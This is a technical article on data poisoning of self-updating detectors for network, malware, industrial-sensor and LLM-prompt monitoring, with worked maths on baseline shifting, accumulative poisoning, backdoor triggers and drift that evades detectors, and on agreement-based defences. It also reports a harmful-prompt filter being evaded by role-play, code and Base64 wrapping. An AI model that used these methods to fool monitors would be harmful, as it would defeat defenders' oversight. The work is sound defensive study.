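# Protecting online detectors from data poisoning: agreement between channels, persistence rules and update budgets

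## How an online detector learns, and how its updates can be poisoned

An online detector is a model that flags anomalies or attacks and keeps updating itself on the data it receives in use. Security teams use these detectors to monitor network traffic and software files, plant operators to monitor sensor readings, and companies with chatbots to filter prompts. A detector's update stream consists of the data, labels and triggers it learns from after deployment. Much of that stream comes from outsiders, some of whom have reason to tamper with it. Poisoning means adding data to the stream to make the detector learn something false, such as that an attack is normal or that normal behaviour is an attack.

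A defender can add gates, which are rules that decide whether a sample or a proposed update may change the detector. Corroboration accepts an update only when a set number of channels agree. A channel is one source of evidence, such as a sensor, a second model or a trusted test set. A dwell time requires a change to persist for a set period before the detector may learn from it. An update budget caps the size or number of updates in a period, or the share that any one source may contribute.

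### Why detectors keep learning

A detector that stops learning goes out of date because of concept drift, a genuine change over time in the data or in what counts as an attack. For a sample x with true label y, drift is a change in the joint distribution P(x, y). *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) distinguishes real drift, which changes P(y|x) and so leaves the old boundary between classes in the wrong place, from virtual drift, which changes only the distribution of x. Virtual drift can still cause false alarms and needless retraining. Drift can happen suddenly or through intermediate states, and a detector has to tell it apart from blips, which are isolated random changes that it should ignore.

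*Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) attributes drift in network data to new services, shifting user behaviour, reconfigured infrastructure and novel attacks. The detector's decision boundary then becomes outdated and produces more false alarms or more misses (*Navigating the Latent Manifold*, 2026). Malware changes partly because its writers work against the detector, and they often submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools (*Trident*, 2026). The usual remedy is to have experts label new samples at intervals and then retrain the detector, which works but is slow and expensive. Harmless software also drifts (*SEED*, 2026), so tracking changes in malware alone is not enough.

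Industrial plants have the same problem. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) cites a testbed that changed so much between two recordings that a detector trained on the older one was useless on the newer. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested LlamaGuard-8B, a filter for harmful text, on 100 unsafe prompts. The filter blocked 72% of them when they were plainly worded. It blocked 50% of the same prompts inside a role-play template, 20% inside program code and 12% in Base64, a standard encoding of data as letters and digits.

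Nobody can check all the data used to retrain a detector. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) observes that true labels for malware usually arrive late, so some detectors train on their own predictions instead. This can cause problems even without an attacker. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues cite a self-updating malware detector that got worse as its unverified guesses fed back into its training. The risk is greater when an outsider can send packets, upload files, type prompts or spoof a sensor. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) use the language of file permissions to say that the attacker has "append" but not "write" access to the training data, since anyone can send something new.

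Attackers may probe a deployed classifier and change their attacks to evade it, which *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) treats as a special kind of drift. The malicious samples really have changed, and the detector should adapt to them. Poisoning instead targets the learning process. Korycki and Krawczyk argue that the drift detectors of their day could not tell a real change from one an attacker had staged, because they measured only how different the new data were.

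### One update, step by step

An online detector computes a score for each sample it receives, such as a network flow, a file, a sensor reading or a prompt. The score is often the sample's distance from what the detector has learned as normal, and the detector raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Neither scoring the sample nor raising an alarm changes the detector.

Next, a trigger may start an update. The simplest detectors have no trigger and update the model with every accepted sample. Others retrain on a schedule, or only on evidence of drift; *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compares both with not retraining. The evidence comes from a drift detector, a second component that monitors the classifier's errors or the statistics of the incoming data. Korycki and Krawczyk describe its usual two-level signal. After a warning,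 the system stores recent samples in a buffer and trains a replacement classifier in the background, which it swaps in when the drift detector gives a full drift signal.

The AdaptiveGuard filter of Yang and colleagues can update on a single prompt. It measures how far the prompt lies from the safe and from the unsafe examples in its training data, using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the data's spread and correlations. If both distances exceed a threshold, the filter updates a small part of its parameters.

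To affect a detector, poisoned data must meet the condition that triggers an update. The industrial detector that Kravchik and colleagues attack learns only from readings that raised no alert, so poisoned readings must pass as normal. An attacker targeting AdaptiveGuard would instead need unusual prompts, because it learns only from prompts that look unfamiliar.

In the last step, the detector's parameters or threshold change, and the updated detector scores the next sample. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues point out that a drift alarm shows that the data have changed, but not that the retrained model is better than the one it would replace. In some of their controlled experiments, automatic replacement did harm. But in thirteen replays of real traffic in time order, always deploying the new model never did worse than never adapting. Gates on updates therefore seem to be needed more to stop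 attackers than to handle ordinary drift.

The three defences act at different points in this loop. A cap on each source's share applies as samples arrive. A dwell time delays the trigger until a change in the data has lasted. Corroboration comes after the trigger but before the detector changes, so a lack of agreement can still stop the proposed update. A cap on the size or number of updates limits the change itself. Many small updates can stay within that cap and still add up to a large change, so the defender can also measure total change from an anchor, a verified earlier state of the detector.

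### What the attacker sees, controls and wants

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attackers by how much they know. A white-box attacker knows the model, its settings and its training data, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. Studies of online poisoning tend to assume a well-informed attacker. Kloft and Laskov defend this assumption by arguing that anyone who eavesdrops on the same application can collect roughly the same innocent data and reconstruct the model. Kravchik and colleagues add that states sponsor many attacks on industrial plants, and that an attacker who does not know the retraining schedule can inject the poison several times. Results under these assumptions describe a bad case for the defender, and a less informed attacker may be less successful.

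The contamination rate, f below, is the share of the update stream that the attacker controls. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) models each incoming sample as the attacker's with a fixed probability. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) instead lets the attacker alter at most K samples in a stream of fixed length. These models are not interchangeable over a long deployment, because an attacker limited to K samples can eventually use them all up, while one with a fixed share can keep poisoning updates. A single share also describes some attackers badly. For example, someone who has taken over one sensor in a plant controls all of that sensor's readings but none from the other sensors. Controlling samples also doesn't necessarily mean controlling their labels, since a person who uploads a file does not normally choose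 the label that an expert later gives it.

An attacker who poisons a detector usually wants it to miss an attack or raise a flood of false alarms. MITRE's *Poison AI/ML Training for Evasion*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, covers both aims. Kravchik and colleagues consider an attacker with a narrower aim, who wants one chosen attack to go unnoticed while normal readings still raise no alarm, since false alarms invite inspection. The poisoned readings must also stay below the alarm threshold, so the attacker has to poison the detector gradually, in steps small enough for each to pass as normal. Poisoning can still fail. In *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), a neural-network detector of industrial attacks withstood poisoning for all ten attacks tested.

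An attacker may also aim to force an update or suppress one. A forced update is one that the attacker causes by imitating a real change. Korycki and Krawczyk describe how false data injected while the stream is stable set off the drift alarm, and the system then discards a good model and adapts to the poison. A suppressed update is a needed update that the attacker prevents by hiding a real change or blocking a gate. During real drift, samples that contradict the change can slow adaptation or cancel it. The result is staleness, the error that grows when a detector does not follow real drift.

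According to Korycki and Krawczyk, scattered single poisoned samples can impair adaptation but will not fake a drift, whereas samples that form a coherent cluster can do both. Where experts label only selected samples, such a cluster also wastes their time, because it looks like the novelty they should examine. An attacker can also hide a change without adding contrary data. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that some patterns of drift escape commonly used detection schemes.

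Attackers also differ in whether they react to the learner. A static attacker fixes the poison before learning starts, while a dynamic attacker, in the terms of Bose and colleagues, observes the learner after each update and chooses the next sample accordingly. The order of the samples affects the result in online learning, so it matters even to an attacker who plans ahead. Wang and Chaudhuri found that attacks designed around the order generally did more damage than attacks that ignored it.

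### A baseline under attack

The arithmetic is easiest to follow on a detector with a single moving part. It keeps a baseline b, which starts at 0, and sounds an alarm when a reading x exceeds b by more than 3. After each reading that passes quietly, it moves the baseline a little towards that reading:

b_new = b + h(x − b), with h = 0.02.

This one-dimensional detector is related to the one for which Kloft and Laskov proved general bounds. Without an attack, it adapts well to modest drift. If the true level moves from 0 to 2, the baseline covers half the distance in about 35 readings. If the level jumps to 5, the baseline can't adapt, because every reading triggers the alarm and is excluded from the baseline.

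Suppose an attacker supplies every reading and always sends b + 3, the highest value that doesn't trigger an alarm. Each step raises b by 0.02 × 3 = 0.06. After 50 steps b has reached 3, and a reading of 6, twice the original limit, passes without an alarm. Every further 50 steps add another 3, and the rule sets no limit on b.

An attacker who sends a constant 3 does much worse, because the baseline reaches only about 1.9 in 50 steps and can never go past 3. An attacker who controls every reading and knows h could work out the rising sequence in advance, so watching the baseline helps only when other people's readings also move it.

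So let the attacker supply each reading with probability f, and let the clean readings average 0. An attacker's reading moves the baseline up by 3h. A clean reading moves it by −hb on average, back towards 0. The expected step is

f × 3h − (1 − f) × hb = h[3f − (1 − f)b].

The attacker's push stays the same size while the pull of the clean readings grows with b. They balance where the bracket is zero, at

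b* = 3f/(1 − f).

On average, each reading multiplies the remaining distance to b* by 1 − h(1 − f), which gives the last column below.

| Attacker's share f | Baseline settles near | Highest quiet reading | Readings to cover half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 3.33 | 38 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 46 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 6 | 69 |
| 0.9 | 27 | 30 | 346 |

Rearranging the formula shows that an attacker needs a share of at least (A − 3)/A to get a reading of size A past the alarm once the baseline has settled. The learning rate h does not affect b*. Halving h makes the attacker wait about twice as long for the same result, but it also makes the detector about twice as slow to follow real drift.

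The derivation assumes that the attacker knows b at every step and can send any value, that the attacker's share stays constant, and that clean readings neither drift nor trigger the alarm. It describes the average baseline, and the actual baseline will vary around it. The one-sided alarm matters because if low readings also triggered the alarm and were left out of the learning, a rising baseline would start to exclude clean readings, and the attacker's share of what remained would grow. Kloft and Laskov warn of this effect, which can let the attacker move the detector quickly once it begins.

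A one-sided alarm, however, does not stop very low readings from pulling the baseline down. A single reading of −200, if the sensor can report one, drops the baseline to −4. Ordinary readings near 0 are then 4 above the baseline and all trigger the alarm. Because the detector does not learn from those readings, the baseline does not recover. An attacker can also use low readings to suppress an update. When the true level rises from 0 to 2, an attacker who controls a tenth of the readings can hold the average baseline at 0 by sending −18 each time, because 0.1 × (−18) exactly offsets 0.9 × 2.

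## What poisoning does to detectors without these defences

A simple moving baseline shifts further as the attacker's share of the readings grows. This relationship is less consistent in experiments on full-sized detectors, where some attackers planted a hidden weakness by poisoning a tiny fraction of the training data, while others needed more poisoned data than clean data to hide a modest attack. The outcome depends on the attacker's goal and knowledge, and on which samples the detector learns from.

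### Scattered samples and false concepts

In 2020 Korycki and Krawczyk divided adversarial drift, meaning poisoning that imitates or disturbs concept drift, into two types. Instance-based poisoning uses scattered single samples with flipped labels or altered features. During a real drift, these samples can make the detector's boundary move too little or too far. Concept-based poisoning uses coherent clusters of samples, which can also make the detector adapt to the attacker's pattern. Filters that look for outliers miss these clusters, but the attacker must know the real data well enough to make them believable.

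Korycki and Krawczyk tested both types of poisoning on twelve data streams of 1 million to 9.6 million samples, two of which recorded attacks on networks or connected devices. They paired five standard drift detectors with the same self-updating decision tree. To simulate instance-based poisoning, they flipped between 5% and 25% of the labels at random. Accuracy dropped but stayed acceptable at 5% and 10%, and at higher rates it often approached random guessing. To simulate concept-based poisoning, they injected between 10 and 100 artificial concepts of 250 samples each. The tree ended up doing worse than random guessing with all five standard detectors.

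A hundred such concepts total 25,000 samples, or 2.5% of the shortest stream and about 0.3% of the longest. False concepts therefore did more damage than flipped labels while making up a far smaller share of the data.

The paper's formula defines the robustness score as the fraction of accuracy lost, but the best method has the highest scores, so the tables seem to show the fraction kept. On that reading, the five drift detectors kept 60% to 69% of their accuracy under label flipping on a stream of network intrusions, and 35% to 47% under false concepts. When only 5% to 30% of the samples had labels, they kept 19% to 28% under false concepts.

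Korycki and Krawczyk's drift detector, a small neural network, scored 0.83 and 0.76 on the fully labelled intrusion stream. Of its two protections, the one that reduces the influence of extreme samples helped more against flipped labels, and the one that models noise in the data helped more against false concepts. A defence against one type of poisoning may therefore do little against the other.

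These experiments date from 2020, and the researchers had no real cases of adversarial drift to work with. They also flipped labels at random, which is closer to heavy noise than to a planned attack.

In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) also flipped labels at random, but at much higher rates. They trained five self-updating classifiers on traffic from connected household and industrial devices (the Internet of Things). With 40% of the training labels flipped, one tree ensemble's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 19.1%, another's from 93.6% to 28.6%, and a third's only from 94.2% to 83.9%.

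The accuracy of two single-tree models stayed at 94.2%, but this does not show that they were robust. Even before the poisoning, their accuracy, precision and recall matched those of a model that gives every sample the more common label. With all the labels flipped, their accuracy was 5.8%, the same as that of a model that always gives the less common label.

### Why a drift alarm is not a poisoning alarm

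Nwokoye and colleagues also checked whether drift alarms coincided with poisoned samples. They report that none did in the label-flipping runs. When they instead added random noise to the features, one of the 24 alarms in the run with the most alarms coincided with a poisoned sample.

No alarm coincided with a flipped label, which is odd. In some runs every training label was flipped and the drift detector still raised up to ten alarms, so any alarm on the training data would have coincided with a flipped sample. The alarms and the flipped labels were probably in different parts of the data, in which case the result is weak evidence about timing.

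The number of drift alarms did not reliably rise with poisoning. One single-tree model raised 13 alarms with no poisoning, 13 with 40% of labels flipped and 10 with all labels flipped. One ensemble raised 2 alarms in one unpoisoned run and 13 in another. A different ensemble raised none when noise was added to every training sample. Nwokoye and colleagues did not repeat their runs to test for significance, but they too warn against treating a drift alarm as proof of poisoning. A gate that opens whenever the drift detector raises an alarm can therefore let in poison along with real change.

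### Gradual poisoning of an industrial detector

*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) tests gradual poisoning on a detector that uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a short window of sensor readings and then reconstructs it. The network reconstructs normal readings closely, and the detector raises an alert when the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, here 0.2. The detector retrains on old data plus new readings that raised no alert. The attacker can falsify sensor readings and knows the network's weights, its settings and the retraining schedule.

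Kravchik and Shabtai wrote two attack algorithms. The simpler one starts from a normal signal and moves halfway towards the signal the attacker wants to hide. If this raises an alert, the algorithm tries a smaller step. If not, the detector retrains on the new signal and the algorithm continues from there. The second algorithm runs the training backwards to work out how a change in the poison would have changed the detector's learned weights, and adjusts the poison accordingly. On overlapping windows of readings, which industrial detectors commonly use, the second algorithm hid larger attacks, but each iteration took 67 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for the simpler one.

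Kravchik and Shabtai first tried the poisoning algorithms on artificial waves running from −1 to 1. When the detector modelled the whole wave at once, both algorithms could hide attacks of up to 0.4, but hiding an attack that large took more poison than there was training data. The amount of poison needed grew almost linearly with the size of the attack. When the detector used overlapping windows, neither algorithm could hide a significant attack at the peak of the wave, where a false reading exceeds anything seen in normal operation. The researchers consider such attacks usually the most valuable, because the false reading makes the plant's controller respond.

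The ten attacks that the detector withstood at full size came from recordings of a scaled-down water treatment plant. When Kravchik and Shabtai shrank the attacks, four got through, at between a third and 70% of their original size:

| Attack in the recordings | Original size | Largest size hidden | Poisoned sequences needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16: water level falsely lowered step by step | 0.893 | 0.551 | 2 |
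| 31: water level set too low | 0.769 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 33: water level set too high | 0.582 | 0.41 | 1 |
| 36: water level set far too low | 1.213 | 0.41 | 1 |

Poisoning accounts for only three of the four attacks, because attack 31's error was already below the alert threshold without it. Adding two related sensors to the model stopped those three, and lowering the threshold to 0.1 stopped attack 31. The extra sensors were inputs to a single model, so this did not test corroboration between channels.

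Kravchik and Shabtai suggest that physical readings are hard to poison because they constrain one another. For instance, a false water level has to fit the measured flow. Their network was also small, so changing its weights enough to accept a false signal disturbed its predictions for clean data and caused false alarms. The failure of two algorithms against one type of network does not rule out a better attack. Kravchik and colleagues later studied poisoning in a setup with two detectors. However, *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports that researchers have studied poisoning of industrial detectors much less than evasion, in which the attacker disguises the attack itself.

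### Damage prepared over many updates

A defender who watches a detector's performance might notice gradual poisoning as a trend. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, found a way to postpone almost all the visible damage until the last update. They attacked image classifiers, not anomaly detectors, but their method exploits gradient descent, which many detectors also use.

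In gradient descent, a model with parameters θ learns from a batch of data by taking a small step that reduces its error on that batch:

θ_new = θ − β g_batch,

where β is the learning rate and g_batch is the gradient, the direction in which the error on the batch rises fastest. To a first approximation, this step changes the error on separate test data by

−β (g_test · g_batch).

The dot product is usually positive, which means the two gradients point in broadly the same direction and the update reduces the test error. An attacker who poisons a single batch can change only g_batch. But both gradients also depend on θ, which earlier updates have shaped. The attacker can use those updates to move the model to a point where the dot product is large and negative for one chosen batch. Training on that "trigger batch" then sharply increases the test error, even if the batch is clean.

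Each preparatory batch must train the model much as a clean batch would, so that accuracy stays high, while pushing the dot product for the trigger batch towards a negative value. The attacker monitors accuracy throughout and stops the preparation if it falls below a set level, such as 80%. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023) explains that spreading the effect over many states of the model lets the attacker avoid conspicuous changes to the samples.

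In the most striking result, the classifier was 82.09% accurate after 1,000 preparatory updates, and one further update on a clean batch cut its accuracy to 27.66%. The classifier sorted images into ten classes, so random guessing would score about 10%. This experiment simulated federated learning, in which many devices send proposed changes to a shared model, and the attacker altered those changes directly.

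An attacker who could alter only the images did much less damage. When every image in the preparatory batches was poisoned, the last update lowered accuracy from 81.2% to 70.1%. A similar poisoned batch without the preparation lowered it by 2.9 percentage points. In another set of runs with a tenth of the data poisoned, the largest drop was about 6 points.

This attack is a problem for any rule that checks updates one at a time, because each preparatory update looks acceptable and the final batch may contain nothing suspicious. Pang and colleagues also tried limiting the length of each gradient. With the loosest limit, accuracy still fell to 27.66%. Final accuracy was 69.5% with a limit ten times tighter and 81.0% with one a hundred times tighter. The limits also slowed ordinary learning.

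A gate that tests each updated model on trusted data before putting it into service should catch the final collapse. But undoing only the last update would leave the model just as vulnerable to the same batch, so the defender would need to return to an anchor from before the preparation began.

### Attacking a malware classifier and its drift detector together

Attackers can also use poison to plant a backdoor. A model with a backdoor works normally until its input contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker chose. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, tried to plant one in a malware classifier that works alongside a drift detector. The drift detector ranks programs by how unfamiliar they look, and in most of the experiments an analyst inspects the top 500. For the attack to succeed, the classifier must label a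 malicious program harmless, and the program must rank below those the analyst inspects.

The attacker knows 10% of the original training data and uses it to train substitute models for designing the trigger. The attacker then adds the trigger to harmless programs and uploads them to a platform from which the defender collects samples. The programs are correctly labelled harmless, but a classifier retrained on them can learn to treat the trigger as a sign of harmlessness. The attacker can then add the same trigger to malware.

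With 100 poisoned Windows programs in the retraining data, up to 100% of the malware carrying the trigger got past the classifier. Poisoning contributed little to this result, because the same trigger made malware look harmless and got up to 100% of it past an unpoisoned classifier too. Poisoning made more difference when the trigger was small. For Android programs with up to 50 altered features, the attack's success rate against the classifier alone rose from about 72% to about 87% after the attacker added 4,000 poisoned programs.

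The drift detector made the attack harder, and adding more poison sometimes lowered the rate at which malware evaded both models. CADE, one of the two drift detectors tested, uses an autoencoder to place programs in a compressed space and measures each program's distance from the average harmless one. As more poisoned programs gather near that average, the autoencoder has too little space to separate them, so it places programs with the trigger further out, where they look unfamiliar again.

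In one configuration, the average distance rose from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of poisoned Windows programs increased from 100 to 1,000. In a larger network, it fell from 0.63 to 0.59, so defenders cannot count on additional poison being easier to detect.

Yang, Lie and Papernot tested the drift detector mainly as an alarm rule that decides what an analyst inspects. They did not test whether it could keep poison out of the training data, because they assumed every sample added for retraining came from the attacker.

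### How large a share each attack needs

An attacker who flips labels at random to ruin overall accuracy needs to flip a large share of the stream. In Korycki and Krawczyk's tests, accuracy was still acceptable with 10% of labels flipped. Hiding a large attack from the industrial autoencoder took even more poisoned data and was not always possible. Attacks that injected false concepts needed far fewer samples.

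A backdoor can need even less poisoned data, because it only has to change the model's response to inputs that contain the trigger. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in network detectors by poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training data (one sample in 100,000). The detectors still performed almost normally on clean traffic. However, the study poisoned a training set, not a live update stream.

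Small percentages can also mislead, because they depend on what the attacker's samples are counted against. Pang and colleagues calculate that poisoning every sample during their preparatory phase amounts to only 4.76% of all the data the model has received. In the malware experiment, 100 poisoned programs make up about 0.3% of the retraining set, if it contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless programs. In both cases the attacker supplied all of the new samples, so a defender who limits each source's share of an update would measure the attacker's share as 100%.

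The damage also depends on what the attacker can access. Some detectors keep a replay buffer, a store of past samples that they mix into each update to avoid forgetting older attacks. Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, poisoned such a buffer in a network detector. Flipping labels with a budget of 1% of the buffer cut accuracy from 99.95% to 0.53%. Training on each new set of attacks in turn, without replay, gave 0.52%, so the flipped labels seem to have removed the buffer's entire benefit.

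Ariffin and colleagues also planted a backdoor that let through 95% to 100% of traffic with the trigger while overall accuracy stayed above 97%. A defender who monitored only accuracy could easily miss it. But both attacks tamper with samples the detector has already stored. An attacker who can only send new traffic would first have to get poisoned samples into the buffer, and could not normally change their labels.

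## Requiring several signals to agree before an update

An attacker who can set off a drift alarm can influence when a detector learns, and sometimes what it learns. Requiring more evidence than a single alarm makes this harder. Under a k-of-n rule, the detector accepts a proposed update only if at least k of its n channels support it. With three channels, the defender might require any two to agree (two-of-three) or all three (three-of-three).

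### How the channels vote

Suppose the readings from a water tank's level sensor have crept upwards for a week, and the detector is about to learn the higher level as normal. The defender could check the change through several kinds of channel:

| Channel | What it measures | It supports the update if |
|---|---|---|
| A second sensor | Flow into and out of the tank | The extra inflow accounts for the higher level |
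| A model with another time window | The past month instead of the past day | The same shift appears over the longer period |
| Another view of the data | Commands sent to the pumps and valves | The commands changed in step with the level |
| A trusted test set | The updated detector's alarms on verified recordings | The detector still catches known attacks and stays quiet on normal data |

A trusted test set checks the updated detector, while the other channels check the incoming data. The test set can also block good updates. If its recordings were made before a real change, they still show the old level as normal, so a detector that has correctly adapted to the new level may fail the test.

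Each channel compares its evidence with a threshold and reports yes or no. The gate counts the yes votes and allows the update if there are at least k. Otherwise the detector keeps its current parameters, and the defender must decide what to do with the rejected data. Discarding the data keeps poison out but leaves the detector stale if the change was real. Storing it gives slower channels time to confirm the change. A person can also settle the disagreement, but this takes time, and an attacker can cause disagreements on purpose.

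The rule must also specify how to count a channel that sends no data. An attacker who jams a sensor can block updates if the missing channel counts as a vote against updating, or can more easily force an update if it counts as a vote in favor.

An alarm starts an update in some detectors and prevents one in others. If a detector updates when any one of n drift alarms sounds, it follows a one-of-n rule, the loosest possible. Other detectors learn only from data that raised no alarm. If any of n models can raise the alarm, these detectors add data to the training set only when all n models classify it as normal, which is the strictest possible rule.

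### The arithmetic for independent channels

Suppose an attacker stages a false change and has probability p of fooling each channel, independently of the others. The probability of fooling at least k of the n channels is

P = Σ C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j), summed over j from k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j channels from n.

With three channels and p = 0.1, there are three ways to fool exactly two channels, each with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009, for a total of 0.027. Adding the 0.001 probability of fooling all three gives a 0.028 probability of fooling the two-of-three rule. The same formula gives the probability that a real change passes if p is instead the probability that a channel recognises the change, here 0.9.

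| Votes required | A false change passes | A real change passes |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 0.271 | 0.999 |
| Two of three | 0.028 | 0.972 |
| Three of three | 0.001 | 0.729 |

Requiring three votes instead of two makes a forced update 28 times less likely, but it raises the probability of rejecting a real change from 2.8% to 27.1%.

If an update requires agreement from k of n channels, an attacker must fool k channels to force an update or silence n − k + 1 to suppress one. Raising k by one therefore means the attacker must fool one more channel to force an update, but silence one fewer to suppress one.

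The difference matters most when the attacker controls a channel outright. If that channel always votes yes, a false change passes a two-of-three rule with probability 0.19 and a three-of-three rule with probability 0.01. If it always votes no, a real change still passes the two-of-three rule with probability 0.81 but can never pass the three-of-three rule.

Adding channels can reduce both kinds of error. With five channels and the same probabilities, a three-of-five rule passes a false change with probability 0.009 and a real one with probability 0.991. But this works only if the new channels fail independently. Channels that share a weakness, such as radio receivers that a single transmitter can mislead, fail together more often than the formula predicts.

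Attackers can also try more than once. If attempts are independent, an attacker facing the two-of-three rule has about an even chance of succeeding within 25 attempts. A lasting real change is also checked repeatedly. Under the three-of-three rule, it passes at the first or second check with probability 0.927. Strict agreement would therefore delay some updates and rarely block one for long if channels missed real changes only at random, but some channels miss the same kind of change every time.

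### Changes that a detector always misses

Hinder and colleagues worked out which changes escape a drift detector that compares the data in two time windows, such as the latest 100 samples and the 100 before them. Assuming unlimited data to remove sampling noise, they found that the detector misses a drift exactly when both windows in every pair it compares have the same average distribution. A more sensitive statistical test does not help, because the two averages are identical.

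To construct such a drift, an attacker can mix two kinds of data, drawing a fraction f(t) from one kind at time t and the rest from the other. Which patterns of f escape depends on the windows:

- When two adjacent windows of length l slide along the stream, the detector misses any pattern that repeats with period l, so that f(t) = f(t + l).
- When the detector compares a sliding window of length l with a fixed reference window, the pattern after the reference period must repeat with period l and have the same average as in the reference period.
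- When the reference window grows to include all past data, the mix can vary freely during the initial period but must then stay constant at that period's average.

Detectors that check for drift only after receiving a whole chunk of data miss any change that takes place entirely within a chunk.

Other weaknesses come from the statistical test. For example, a test that examines each feature separately misses a change in how the features vary together.

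Combining detectors reduces these gaps if an alarm from any one of them is enough. Hinder and colleagues show that a drift then goes unnoticed only if it escapes every detector. Suppose one detector uses sliding windows of 100 samples and another uses windows of 150. A drift that escapes both must repeat every 100 and every 150 samples, and therefore every 50.

If both detectors must raise an alarm, the system misses any drift that either one misses. It therefore misses patterns that repeat every 100 samples, even if the 150-sample detector catches them every time, and it also misses patterns that repeat every 150 samples. Waiting for a second or third check does not help.

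Hinder and colleagues' experiments contain examples of this disagreement. They ran each test 500 times on artificial streams of 1,000 samples and recorded the smallest p-value in each stream (values near zero are strong evidence of drift). For a periodic drift, a detector with a fixed reference window of 100 samples mostly gave p-values between 0.28 and 0.63, so it usually missed the drift. A detector with a reference window of 150 samples gave values of 0.00. Requiring both alarms would therefore usually miss a drift that an any-alarm rule would catch. The predictions matched the results with one exception.

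These experiments tested only alarms, and no model learned from the streams. For an update gate that waits for drift alarms, the result means that requiring strict agreement helps prevent forced updates but makes it easier to suppress updates. An attacker could keep the gate closed by timing a new type of attack to a rhythm that one detector misses. The attacker would need to know that detector's windows and control the timing closely. Hinder and colleagues also caution that such hidden patterns may be numerically unstable.

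Missing a change is sometimes useful. An operator looking for leaks in a water distribution network doesn't need alarms about the daily and weekly cycles in demand. Hinder and colleagues found that a detector with one-day windows picked out weekends, while one with one-week windows mainly picked out the leak. An any-alarm rule over both would raise an alarm every weekend. A defender could instead cover the gaps by choosing channels that use different methods. For instance, detectors that look for change inside a single window do not have the gaps caused by comparing two windows.

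### Poisoning an industrial detector through one sensor

Kravchik and colleagues tested the requirement that signals agree on a detector that keeps learning. In their experiments, the attacker controls one sensor in an industrial plant and knows the detector's parameters and retraining schedule. The plant's controller receives the same false readings as the detector, so if the sensor reports a low level in a full tank, the controller keeps filling it until it overflows.

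The detector is again an autoencoder that retrains on readings that raised no alert. It reconstructs sequences of readings from several sensors and valves, and its error at each moment is the largest gap between a measured value and its reconstruction. It raises an alert only if the error stays above a threshold throughout a detection window, which prevents false alarms from short spikes.

The attacker adds one poisoned sample at a time, and the detector retrains after each. Kravchik and colleagues used the two kinds of algorithm from *Can't Boil This Frog*, a simple step-by-step one and one that runs the training backwards. They stopped each after 300 iterations.

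The researchers tried to hide seven attacks on a scaled-down water treatment plant, each falsifying a water level, from an autoencoder. They had to simulate the attacks by altering normal recordings, because the plant's attack recordings did not include the true sensor values. When the autoencoder used sequences of two readings, the step-by-step algorithm hid all seven attacks, with between 1 and 11 poisoned samples each. The defender did much better in *Can't Boil This Frog*, where a similar detector for the same plant withstood ten full-size attacks, so robustness seems to depend heavily on the details of the set-up.

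Longer sequences made poisoning harder. At the standard threshold of 0.2, the step-by-step algorithm needed one or two samples to hide each of four abrupt attacks from a detector with two-reading sequences, and between 5 and 32 samples with 30-reading sequences. The F1 score, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of alerts that are correct, fell only slightly, from 0.846 with single readings to 0.828 with 30-reading sequences.

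A lower threshold also helped. Two attacks that changed the reading gradually needed only one or two poisoned samples at a threshold of 0.2, whatever the sequence length. At 0.1, neither algorithm could hide one of these attacks from a detector with sequences of ten or more readings.

On the plant's recordings, Kravchik and colleagues could lower the threshold to 0.05 without causing false alarms. However, the threshold also determines which readings the detector may learn from, so a low threshold could exclude readings the detector needs during real drift. Their experiments did not measure this effect.

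### Two detectors with different time windows

As a third defence, Kravchik and colleagues ran two autoencoders in parallel, one on sequences of 2 readings and one on sequences of 22. Either could raise an alert. The system learns only from readings that raise no alert, so both autoencoders must pass a reading before it can be used in an update.

They tested the pair on artificial waves ranging from −0.5 to 0.5, using only the step-by-step algorithm. The table gives the number of poisoned samples needed to hide a false reading 0.4 or 0.5 away from the true one.

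| Sequence length | To hide a difference of 0.4 | To hide a difference of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 22 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 and 22 together | 12 | 62 |

The pair needed more poison than the two separate detectors combined. The original training set was as long as ten poisoned samples, and hiding the larger attack from the pair took poison more than six times as long as that set. Supplying that much would take a long time, during which the plant might change or an operator might notice. The attack still succeeded in both cases, so requiring agreement made poisoning harder but did not prevent it.

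The experiment does not isolate the effect of requiring agreement before an update. A second detector helps in two ways, because the poison must get past both models during training and the final attack must get past both afterwards. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed a comparison in which both models could raise alarms but only one decided what entered the training set. They also gave no detection scores for the pair and did not test it on data with real drift.

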